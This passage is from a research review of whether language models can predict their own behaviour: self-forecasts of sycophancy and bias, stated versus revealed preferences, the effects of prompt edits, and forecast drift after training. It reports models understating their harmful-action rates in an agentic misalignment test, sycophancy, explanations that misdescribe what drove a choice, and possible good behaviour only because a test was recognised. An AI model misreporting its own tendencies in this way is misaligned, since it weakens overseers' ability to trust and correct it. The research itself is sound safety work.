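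Some models rated themselves most resistant to pressure in the subjects where they gave in most, so their sycophancy answers were useful when reversed. When the researchers used part of the data to learn whether to reverse each model's ranking, the correlation for paired comparisons with the exact questions rose from 0.23 to 0.35. This correction can be used only for behavior that has already been measured, because the measurements are needed to decide which rankings to reverse.

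Researchers can also have another AI write similar scenarios and count how often the model shows the behavior in them, instead of questioning the model. This was the most expensive method, and its correlation averaged only 0.14. But it was the best method for agentic misalignment, with a correlation of 0.56. Giving the scenario writer the original prompts lowered that correlation to 0.27. The new scenarios copied the format of the originals but often lost the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

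### A learned picture of AI assistants

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe a typical AI assistant because that is what they learned about. Their training text contains many statements about how such systems behave, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. The agreement between models supports this explanation. On DiscrimEval, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 with each other but at only 0.35 with the reporting model's own behavior. The models also answered consistently when asked the same question repeatedly, so random variation in the forecasts can't explain their low accuracy.

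Another possible explanation is that the tasks were too hard to forecast, but this could account for only some of the results. In PropensityBench and the two airline tests, even the best-informed forecasts used only the opening state, while the behavior depended on a long interaction. A model that could predict its own responses might still be unable to predict what the simulated customer would say ten turns later. On the three exam tests, DiscrimEval and MASK, however, the exact questions contained everything that defined a condition, and the first-person forecasts still averaged only 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the generic ones. In the agentic misalignment test, models read the full prompt, including all the emails, and still understated their rate of harmful actions by 33 points.

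The study is less informative about the safest models. Blandfort and Pawar excluded nine combinations of model and test because the model never misbehaved, and eight of these involved frontier models. Some of these models may have behaved well because they recognized the test, but the researchers couldn't check this.

The comparison between frontier and smaller models used only DiscrimEval and the three exam tests. The frontier models' self-reports had a correlation 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is compatible with either no gain or a useful one. Across all twelve entries, exam performance and the quality of self-reports had a correlation of 0.48, but this could easily be chance with so few entries (p ≈ 0.12). There is even less evidence that any gain would reflect self-knowledge, because the frontier models' forecasts based on the exact questions fit smaller models'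 behavior about as well as their own.

### Stated preferences and revealed behavior

Other researchers compare what models say they value or prefer with what their choices reveal. Most of these statements aren't self-forecasts in the strict sense because they don't include a rate, but a model still has to predict its behavior across many situations to make them accurately.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and turned them into 2,262 requests for advice. In one request, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking the trip, while all the human raters preferred waiting. The researchers asked 25 models to rate their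 agreement with the statements from 1 to 7, then sampled each model's advice 20 times per request.

Every model rated itself below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison used only requests on which human raters were divided, so that an obviously correct choice wouldn't hide a model's tendency. The mismatch is hard to interpret, because a rating of 3 out of 7 isn't a forecast of a rate below 50%. Comparing statements within each model is more useful. Stronger agreement with a statement didn't consistently go with more advice of that kind, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

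In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a much closer match between models' preferences and their advice. They asked five frontier models to choose between two donation recipients at a time, from a set of 72, and ranked the recipients by how often each model chose them. In separate sessions, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The two rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

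The same preferences were poor predictors of how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers detected no effect, but they ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

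The similarity between the question and the behavior probably explains much of this pattern. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" ask for nearly the same choice, so a model's answer to the first is almost a sample of how it answers the second. Blandfort and Pawar also point out that studies of this kind lack a baseline that doesn't use the model being tested. If all five models prefer the same recipients, one model's preferences could predict another model's advice almost as well as that model's own preferences do.

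Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether specific questions predict behavior better than broad ones. They asked eleven models either about personality traits or about a particular behavior, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game. Answers about personality didn't predict behavior. Answers about the particular behavior had an average correlation of 0.40 with risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Results varied widely between models. In a summary that also included a test of implicit bias, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53.

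In that design, the model could see its earlier answers and act consistently with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relationship between answers and behavior largely disappeared for most models, and the drop was sharpest for sycophancy. The relationship held mainly for behaviors that depended little on the immediate prompt. The separation matters because a developer who asks about a model's tendencies before release will not include the answers in every later user's conversation.

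The choice of answer options can also widen or narrow the apparent gap between the values a model states and those its choices reveal. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by answering abstract questions about pairs of them. They compared these stated rankings with the rankings revealed by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one value from each pair, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers dropped those answers.

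Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, lowering many models' correlations to zero or below. Many models chose neutral answers so often that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking. A gap between stated and revealed values can therefore arise because a model had to express a preference it barely holds. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, but this didn't reliably improve the match between its choices and the ranking, and often worsened it.

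Even consistent stated preferences may not predict how a model will act. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices between outcomes. These rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind, but judging by the paper's title, the preferences failed to motivate the models in other tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from models' answers with the models' choices in the final round of economic games, where they no longer need to plan ahead. The most consistent mismatch was over how much money the model itself received.

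### Why single-prompt forecasts can still be accurate

A model can predict its behavior on single prompts accurately without being able to predict how that behavior varies between situations. Suppose a model gives up 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18% of its correct answers in five subjects with the same number of questions each. If it always predicts that it will keep its answer, its predictions will be right 90% of the time. But its forecast is the same for every subject, so it can't be used to identify where the model is most likely to give up a correct answer.

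The range of situations matters too. In Gondil's refusal test, a model could predict most of its refusals just by recognizing harmful requests. Blandfort and Pawar asked models for finer distinctions, such as whether they would give in more often on law than on chemistry, where there may be no obvious clue.

Training also affects how well models predict their own behavior. The models that Binder and colleagues tested beat the simplest baseline only after fine-tuning on their own answers. Blandfort and Pawar's main results come from models without such training.

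Self-simulation, if models do it, also works on only one prompt at a time. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network contains the rate of a behavior across many situations. When they fine-tuned models to predict single responses, the models' forecasts across situations barely changed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in the exact-question method the model forecasts each question separately and the researchers do the averaging. If the model could accurately simulate its response to each question, the average would also be accurate. The low correlations therefore suggest that untrained models either don't simulate their responses reliably or don't use those simulations when they answer.

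There is also evidence that models can sometimes report a general tendency. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that its code is insecure, without being trained to say so. That tendency was strong and came from recent training. A model might recognize such a tendency but be unable to forecast which programming tasks bring it out most often.

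Blandfort and Pawar propose training a probe to predict an open model's behavior rates from its activations, but they haven't done this yet. If the probe succeeded where the model's own forecasts failed, the model would contain information about its tendencies that its forecasts don't reflect.

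## Can a model predict how a change to the prompt would change its behavior?

In Karvonen and colleagues' earlier example, renaming a function's two inputs cut the share of Gemma-3-27B's responses that misstated the function's range from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. To predict that drop, a model would have to forecast the difference between two rates. With training, models can predict such effects roughly as well as a much stronger model that only reads the conversation. In the broadest test, though, a second model trained on the same records did just as well. Without training, models often misjudge which edits would change their answers, although their explanations help observers predict their behavior on some kinds of question.

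### Forecasting a difference

Let p₀ be the behavior rate with the original prompt and p₁ the rate with the edited one. If a model's forecasts of the two rates are off by e₀ and e₁, its forecast of the difference p₁ − p₀ is off by e₁ − e₀, so an error common to both cancels out. For example, a model that underestimates the rate of an undesirable behavior by 20 percentage points on both prompts still forecasts the effect of the edit correctly. But a model that forecasts 0% for every prompt predicts that no edit will change the rate.

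How much an edit to the prompt changes the rate of a behavior also depends on the starting rate. Suppose an edit adds or subtracts 2 from the log-odds of the behavior, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Adding 2 raises a rate of 50% to 88%, but subtracting 2 from a rate of 99% lowers it only to 93%. A forecaster therefore has to know both how much the edit shifts the log-odds and how close the starting rate was to 50%.

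The function in the example multiplies a random number by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Karvonen and colleagues tried many edits besides the one that removed the error.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Inputs named "max" and "min" (original) | 87% |
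| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Original names, function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to look for bugs | 43% |

Changing either name removes most of the error, while a comment explaining the inputs hardly helps. A programmer might guess that the names mislead the model, but these two effects are harder to guess.

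### How CHIVE finds and tests edits

These results come from an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). For the main evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues started with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each at temperature 1. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and picked out unexpected behaviors that occurred at least 30% of the time. For each behavior, it wrote a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response showed it. An agent then tried 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling 30 new responses after each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same question about every response.

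Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would move the rate by at least 30 points in either direction. The forecaster sees the conversation, the original rate and a description of the edit, and judges whether the claim is true. With the cutoffs described earlier (at least 50 points for a true claim, at most 15 for a false one), the claim about renaming the inputs "a" and "b" is true, and a claim about the explanatory comment would be false. The request to look for bugs moved the rate by about 44 points, so a claim about it would count as neither. Even the false claims are plausible, because the investigating agent thought those edits were worth testing.

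Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma fairly well from the conversation alone, with an AUROC of 0.81. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.82 and 0.79.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave these outside models tools that read Gemma's activations and describe them in words or as lists of labeled features. None of the three tools improved the forecasts. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never said that one caused the other. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. The activations may lack this information, or the tools may fail to extract it.

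### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two models to judge such claims about themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After each of its responses, the model read a claim and answered "Yes" or "No". To save money, the researchers measured each rate in the training data from 10 responses instead of 30. The standard error of a difference between two such rates can reach 22 percentage points, so some of the training answers were probably wrong.

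Both models improved substantially on investigations held out from training. Some came from the same source as the training data, and others came from PETRI, a tool in which another AI plays a user and leads the model through scenarios designed to reveal misconduct. On every set, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had no training on their records. Opus had investigated the smaller model's behavior, so the smaller model might have improved only by learning a stronger model's judgment. But the larger model, which investigated its own behavior, also improved.

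The training also carried over to hints, which it had not targeted. In one test, a user described a personal conflict and added an opinion about who was at fault. In the other, an MMLU exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. In both tests, the model had given the suggested answer and had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The table shows how often each forecaster said "Yes". A perfect forecaster would say "Yes" 100% of the time in the "hint mattered" columns and 0% of the time in the others.

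| Forecaster | Opinions: hint mattered | Opinions: it didn't | Exam: hint mattered | Exam: it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

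Each test had equal numbers of both kinds of case, so the trained Qwen3-8B was right about 87% of the time on opinions, while Opus was right 78% of the time. On exam questions, it was right only 65% of the time, while Opus was right about 83% of the time. Knowing the correct answers may have helped Opus there, because a model that already knows an answer doesn't need the hint. The larger trained model told the cases apart better than its low rates of "Yes" suggest. Its AUROC was much better than its yes-or-no accuracy, so its errors came mostly from using too high a threshold for saying "Yes".

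### Why two tests of privileged access disagree

To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This result adds to the mixed evidence on privileged access from single-prompt forecasts and directly conflicts with a study of the same two models.

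*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict what a target model would do without it. Each forecast had to say whether the answer would change and give the answer without the hint. When the target was Qwen3-8B, Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. When the target was Llama, Llama got both right 63.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Qwen.

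| | Karvonen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Many unexpected behaviors in responses of up to 500 tokens | One letter, from A to D |
| Edit | Almost any change, described in words | Removal of a hint with fixed wording |
| Forecast | Whether a rate would move by at least 30 points | Whether the answer would change, and the answer without the hint |
| Original response | Shown to the forecaster | Not shown |
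| Training examples per target | 23,944 | 12,642 |
| Advantage in predicting itself | None found | 25 points for Qwen, 7 for Llama |

Response length is probably an important difference between the hint test and CHIVE. Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, which takes one pass through the network. This kind of self-simulation could explain why models predict their own short answers well. Llama can answer the question too, but it would get its own answer and have to learn where Qwen's differs. In CHIVE, one pass can't simulate a long response, let alone 30 of them, and the forecaster sees only a description of the edit, not the edited prompt. Repeating the hint test with longer and longer responses would show whether length explains the disagreement.

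The advantage is also smaller on the part of the task that the two studies share. Li and colleagues used macro F1 to score predictions of whether the answer would change. This metric runs from 0 to 100 and weights the "changed" and "unchanged" cases equally. Qwen scored 87.0 when predicting its own changes and Llama scored 70.5 when predicting Qwen's, which is still a large gap. When the two models predicted Llama's changes, the gap was only 2.9 points.

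Karvonen and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none on sycophancy. Or a model may first have to learn its general habits from the training data, as an outsider would, before it can use any private information about itself. Learning how a model responds to one hint takes fewer examples than learning how it behaves across thousands of kinds of prompt, so even 23,944 claims may be too few.

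Similarity between models could also account for some of the advantage that Li and colleagues found. In another of their tasks, models learned to describe what kinds of text activate a given internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The closely related Llama 3 8B did this as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, and Qwen did worse. The hint test compared only Qwen and Llama, so it can't separate self-knowledge from the effect of having a similar network.

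Without training, models' answers to either question are unreliable. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases in Li and colleagues' test, but in 99% or more of cases in the hint tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The tests used different hints and wording, but in both, the predictions gave little indication of which hints changed the model's behavior. Training can fix this, but it may also alter the behavior being explained, a problem that *Introspective Coupling* examines.

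### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Instead of judging one edit at a time, a model could state how much each feature of a situation matters to it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with the two GPT-4o models they had trained to choose for invented people. An option's score combined its five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height:

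S = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅

where oᵢ is the normalized value of attribute i and wᵢ is its weight, drawn at random between −100 and 100. The person always chose the option with the higher score. Accurate weights predict the effect of any edit to the attributes, because changing oᵢ by some amount changes the score by wᵢ times that amount.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the invented people and tested them on the other half. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best explained the models' choices rose from about 0.5 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. This is close to the best result for people in similar studies, about 0.80.

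The improvement extended to preferences the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new people and kinds of choice, where the models relied on their own assumptions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. But common sense about what people want in a cereal, for example, could produce similar weights without any self-knowledge. A second model trained on the same reports would be a useful comparison.

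The weights a model reports can be in the right order and still mispredict how an edit to the prompt would change its choice. Suppose a model choosing between two condos weights natural light at 80 and quiet at 20, but reports 60 and 40. Condo A is ahead by 0.3 on light and condo B is ahead by 0.3 on quiet, so A leads by 18 points under the true weights and by 6 under the reported ones. If an edit increases B's lead on quiet to 0.9, the reported weights predict a switch to B, but the model still chooses A by 6 points. Small errors in the weights matter most when the options are nearly tied.

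### Finding the smallest edit that changes an answer

Researchers can also let the model choose the edit. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to rewrite a prompt so that their own answer would change to a specified new one, then gave them the rewritten prompt. Models did worst on school mathematics, where most gave the intended answer in fewer than 10% of cases. For example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered "16 pounds" to a problem about a care package. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

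This failure reflects both poor arithmetic and poor self-prediction. A model could know exactly how it solves such problems and still fail to write one whose answer is 25. Models succeeded considerably more often in mathematics when the earlier exchange, including the target answer, stayed in the conversation, so running the edited prompt in a fresh context is a fairer test.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues avoided the arithmetic problem by using simple yes-or-no predictions. In one task, a model saw a person's age and education and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They ran the model on all 1,920 combinations, so they knew which edits would flip each answer and which of those edits was smallest. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with seven models from 2024 and early 2025.

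When asked only for an edit that would change the answer, models nearly always succeeded, but their edits were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on house prices its edits overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the range of possible houses. To get a price above $1.5 million, it often proposed the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

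When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, models found a smallest sufficient edit only 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. A model can predict that a mansion will cost more than a cottage without any self-knowledge, but to find the smallest edit it has to predict where its own answer changes.

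Randomness explains little of this. Mayne and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B with 50 wordings of the income prompt at temperature 1, and 91.4% of its unsuccessful edits failed under all 50. Trouble measuring the size of an edit doesn't fully explain it either, because the reasoning models could measure size almost perfectly and still chose the wrong edits.

The models may not have been predicting their own behavior. Mayne and colleagues examined 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer. The reasoning described the decisions as if they came from some other system. Telling the model to predict its own answer to each candidate edit raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

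Asking a model to identify the important words before it edits them doesn't reliably help. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), this made the edits smaller and more like those people would choose, but less faithful to what drove the model's decisions. Another benchmark, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), runs each proposed edit several times and counts it as successful only if more than half of the responses differ from the original answer, which is a better test for models whose answers vary between runs.

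### Explanations that help an observer

A model that can't find its own tipping point may still convey something useful about how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. Five other models served as observers. Each predicted the new answer once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

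NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG is the share of an observer's error that explanations remove. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Most pairs were about medical, financial or employment records, and the two questions in each of these pairs differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

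Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models' answers vary between runs, but better explanations could have helped considerably. An observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding figures were 91% and 35%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again. Ethical dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of the seven kinds of question, at 6%,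 compared with 43% for diabetes questions.

As described earlier, these explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in NSG than other models' explanations. Most of their value therefore came from information that another model could also have supplied. A useful explanation also doesn't show that the model could have made the forecast itself, because the observer makes the forecast.

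*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and AI judges predict a model's answers to edited questions, partly by countering their tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. The size of the benefit varied with how the researchers built the edited questions.

On CHIVE's unusual behaviors and open-ended prompts, explanations from untrained models didn't help observers. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on the explanations from their investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident but often wrong claims about the effects of specific edits.

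### Which edits are predictable

The effect of an edit is easiest to predict when the edited words are connected to the behavior in a way that makes sense. Given a tabloid headline that a television star "gave the crew more than expected", Gemma invented a story about the star's secret charity. When "crew" was changed to "fans", the charity disappeared from the story, apparently because Gemma had interpreted the crew as the recipients of a gift. Someone who noticed this interpretation could predict the effect of the edit.

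Even when a behavior has a coherent cause, the model's own account may leave it out. In one investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when that show came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. In its written reasoning, the model attributed the choice to the show's popularity. A forecast based on that reasoning would have missed the effect of moving the show.

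Other effects have no cause that anyone can currently describe. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. If two names are almost equally likely, a small edit can considerably change how often each appears, and the meaning of the edit doesn't indicate which name will become more likely. The description of an edit may also leave out a detail that matters. "Remove this character from the story" can produce several different prompts, and if their effects differ, a forecaster who sees only the description can't know which effect to predict.

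Karvonen and colleagues filtered out most such cases for their main evaluation. They kept claims with a concrete cause, removed edits whose effects didn't reproduce or that changed several things at once, and balanced true and false claims. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. The filtering makes sense for comparing forecasting methods, but the resulting scores overstate everyday accuracy, because someone who wants to know what an edit will do can't first set aside the edits with no clear cause.

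On the full set of Gemma claims, outside forecasters scored a few points lower. Even this set leaves out behaviors that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses and effects between 15 and 50 points, so accuracy on arbitrary edits could be even lower.

On the claims with the least concrete causes, the trained models predicted their own behavior slightly better than Opus 4.8 predicted it. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for Opus 4.8, and Qwen3.5-397B had 0.85, compared with 0.81. The trained models may have learned from the training records about habits that a general reader wouldn't know. Another model trained on those records might have learned about the same habits, but the comparison between Qwen and Llama used only the filtered claims, which had concrete causes. It found no privileged access on those claims, where reading the conversation already works well, and it didn't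 test the edits on which private information might help most.

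## Do self-forecasts stay accurate when the model changes?

Drift is a change in a model's behavior after the model has made or learned a forecast. Further training, a new setting or a long conversation can cause it. Announcing a forecast can also change the behavior it describes. When training changes how a model answers single prompts, its forecasts often change too. The evidence is weaker for forecasts of rates across many situations. When researchers asked models how training had changed their safety, the models did worse than chance.

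Whether a self-forecast stays accurate depends largely on how the model produces it. Suppose a model has stored the fact that it refuses 30% of medical questions. If new training raises the rate to 60%, the stored fact will be wrong. But if the model forecasts by self-simulation, working out internally how it would respond, the forecast comes from the same changed network as the behavior, so it should change when the behavior does.

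### Training a model to behave differently

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether self-forecasts stay accurate after a model changes, using a version of GPT-4o they had already trained to predict features of its own short answers. They trained it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about the model's own behavior. For example, if the model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", a forecast of "o" as the second character would match its old behavior and "h" would match its new behavior.

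On held-out prompts where the behavior had changed, 35.4% of forecasts matched the new behavior and 21.7% matched the old. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. Forecasts still matched the new behavior more often after the researchers adjusted the test so that guessing the most common answer worked equally well before and after the change, so the model hadn't just become more predictable.

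Still, at least 43% of the forecasts matched neither version. Models also lost the skill when Binder and colleagues used more than about 1,000 examples of the new behavior. Early tests suggested that mixing in self-prediction examples would help, but the researchers didn't do this in the main experiment.

Self-reports can also lag behind a change in behavior. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* uses Qwen3-32B to repeat the experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues taught models to choose for invented people. The model was never trained to describe its choices. At an early checkpoint, its choices followed the intended weights (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. Asking the model about its new preferences at that point would have revealed little. At a checkpoint three times as far into training, the two correlations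 were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well, but their reports never became accurate.

The lag may be due to where the network stores the preferences. As the reports improved, the layers that mattered most for the choices shifted five or six places earlier in the network. The researchers suggest that a preference must be available early enough for later layers to put it into words. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

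### When learning a record changes the behavior

A developer could also train a model directly on its own behavior rates. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models and found that the training changed the rates.

The researchers measured each model's bias toward saying "yes". Answering "yes" affirms a behavior in some test questions, while answering "no" affirms it in others. The bias is how much more often a model affirmed the behavior when that meant saying "yes". It varies between models much more than their overall rates of agreement do, so general knowledge of AI assistants does little to help predict it. In training, each model saw several questions of one kind and learned to state how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The researchers then tested it on 40 categories left out of training.

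The table shows how well each model's forecasts correlated with its behavior. The last column shows how far training moved the behavior itself.

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
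| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

Llama's behavior changed the most, and its forecasts fit its new behavior much better than its old behavior, although Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama still partly describes its old behavior. Only Qwen's forecasts fit the old behavior better. These correlations can't detect a shift that affects every category equally, so a model could rank the categories correctly and still state outdated rates.

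Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Training a model on a record of its old behavior creates a new model, which needs a new record. Repeating the measurement and training would lead to a fixed point, where the record matches the model's behavior, only if the behavior changed less each time. Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round.

Some of the apparent gains on other tests did not come from self-knowledge. On DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation for the cross-model mean, which doesn't use Llama's self-reports, also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama behave more like other models. There was no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

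### Forecasts that follow the current model

*Introspective Coupling* reports a more encouraging result for single prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its response would change if they removed part of a prompt. For exam questions, that part was a hint such as "Hint: A"; for stories about personal conflicts, it was an instruction about judging the writer; and for requests the model might refuse, it was a description of the user. They worked out the correct forecasts from the original model's behavior and never updated them.

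The training minimized the sum of two averages:

average of [−ln p(e | q)] + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

Here q is a question about the model's behavior, e is the correct forecast, x is an ordinary prompt and y is a response to it. p₀ is the original model's probabilities, and p is those of the model in training. The left-hand term trains the model to give the correct forecast. The right-hand term, called a regularizer, uses the KL divergence to penalize the model for responding to ordinary prompts differently from the original. The weight λ, which was 1 in the main experiment, sets the size of the penalty.

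The model's behavior still shifted somewhat. On the exam questions, it gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, about 86% of the time. Where the old and new behavior implied different forecasts, the model's forecasts favored its new behavior in 79% of cases on the exam questions, 82% on the personal conflicts and 63% on refusals. A model that had only memorized its training answers would have favored the old behavior, because all of those answers described it.

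To test whether the new behavior was just easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to forecast the new model's behavior. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, which was less often than the new model was right about itself and as often as the new model was right about the original. The researchers found the same pattern on the exam questions in four other models.

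Without the regularizer, only about 54% of the exam cases kept their original answers, and the forecasts instead fit the original model better than the current one. A penalty with λ as low as about 0.005 was enough to prevent this.

The researchers suggest that self-forecasts stay accurate only if most of the training answers are correct for the model as it changes. They tested this by writing new training answers at every step, with a chosen share correct for the current model and the rest wrong. The forecasts favored the model's current behavior when at least 70% of the answers were correct, and their accuracy collapsed when 60% or fewer were correct. The model's similarity to the original stayed at about 50% throughout, so the correctness of the training answers mattered more than this similarity.

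The 70% threshold probably isn't general. It comes from one model and one task, at a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) five times that of the main experiment. At the lower rate, wrong answers did little damage. In another test, all the training answers described Llama 3.1 8B, whose correct forecasts match Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen's forecasts still fit its own behavior best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Raising the learning rate strengthened the preference for current behavior, even though it moved the model further from what the training answers described. The researchers acknowledge that this result is evidence against their explanation.

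An experiment on the model's activations gives some idea of how the forecasts stay accurate as the model changes. The researchers took pairs of exam prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one prompt to the other, one layer and position at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's answer and its forecast. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the regularizer, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the untrained model. This suggests that the forecast reuses computation that also produces the answer.

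That correlation is for the model's answer with the hint, but the forecast is about its answer without the hint. For the answer without the hint, the effects were smaller and were correlated only when the researchers copied from a prompt where the hint mattered to one where it didn't.

The model's forecasts also tracked changes in its behavior caused by other training. Alongside the forecasting examples, the researchers trained the model to answer nonsense science questions, without training it to forecast those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions and for 79.8% of similar questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training predicted the retrained model's behavior no better than chance. The forecasts also tracked shifts caused by more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic replies that make models more sycophantic.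 A developer could therefore include forecasting examples in later rounds of training without repeatedly rewriting them.

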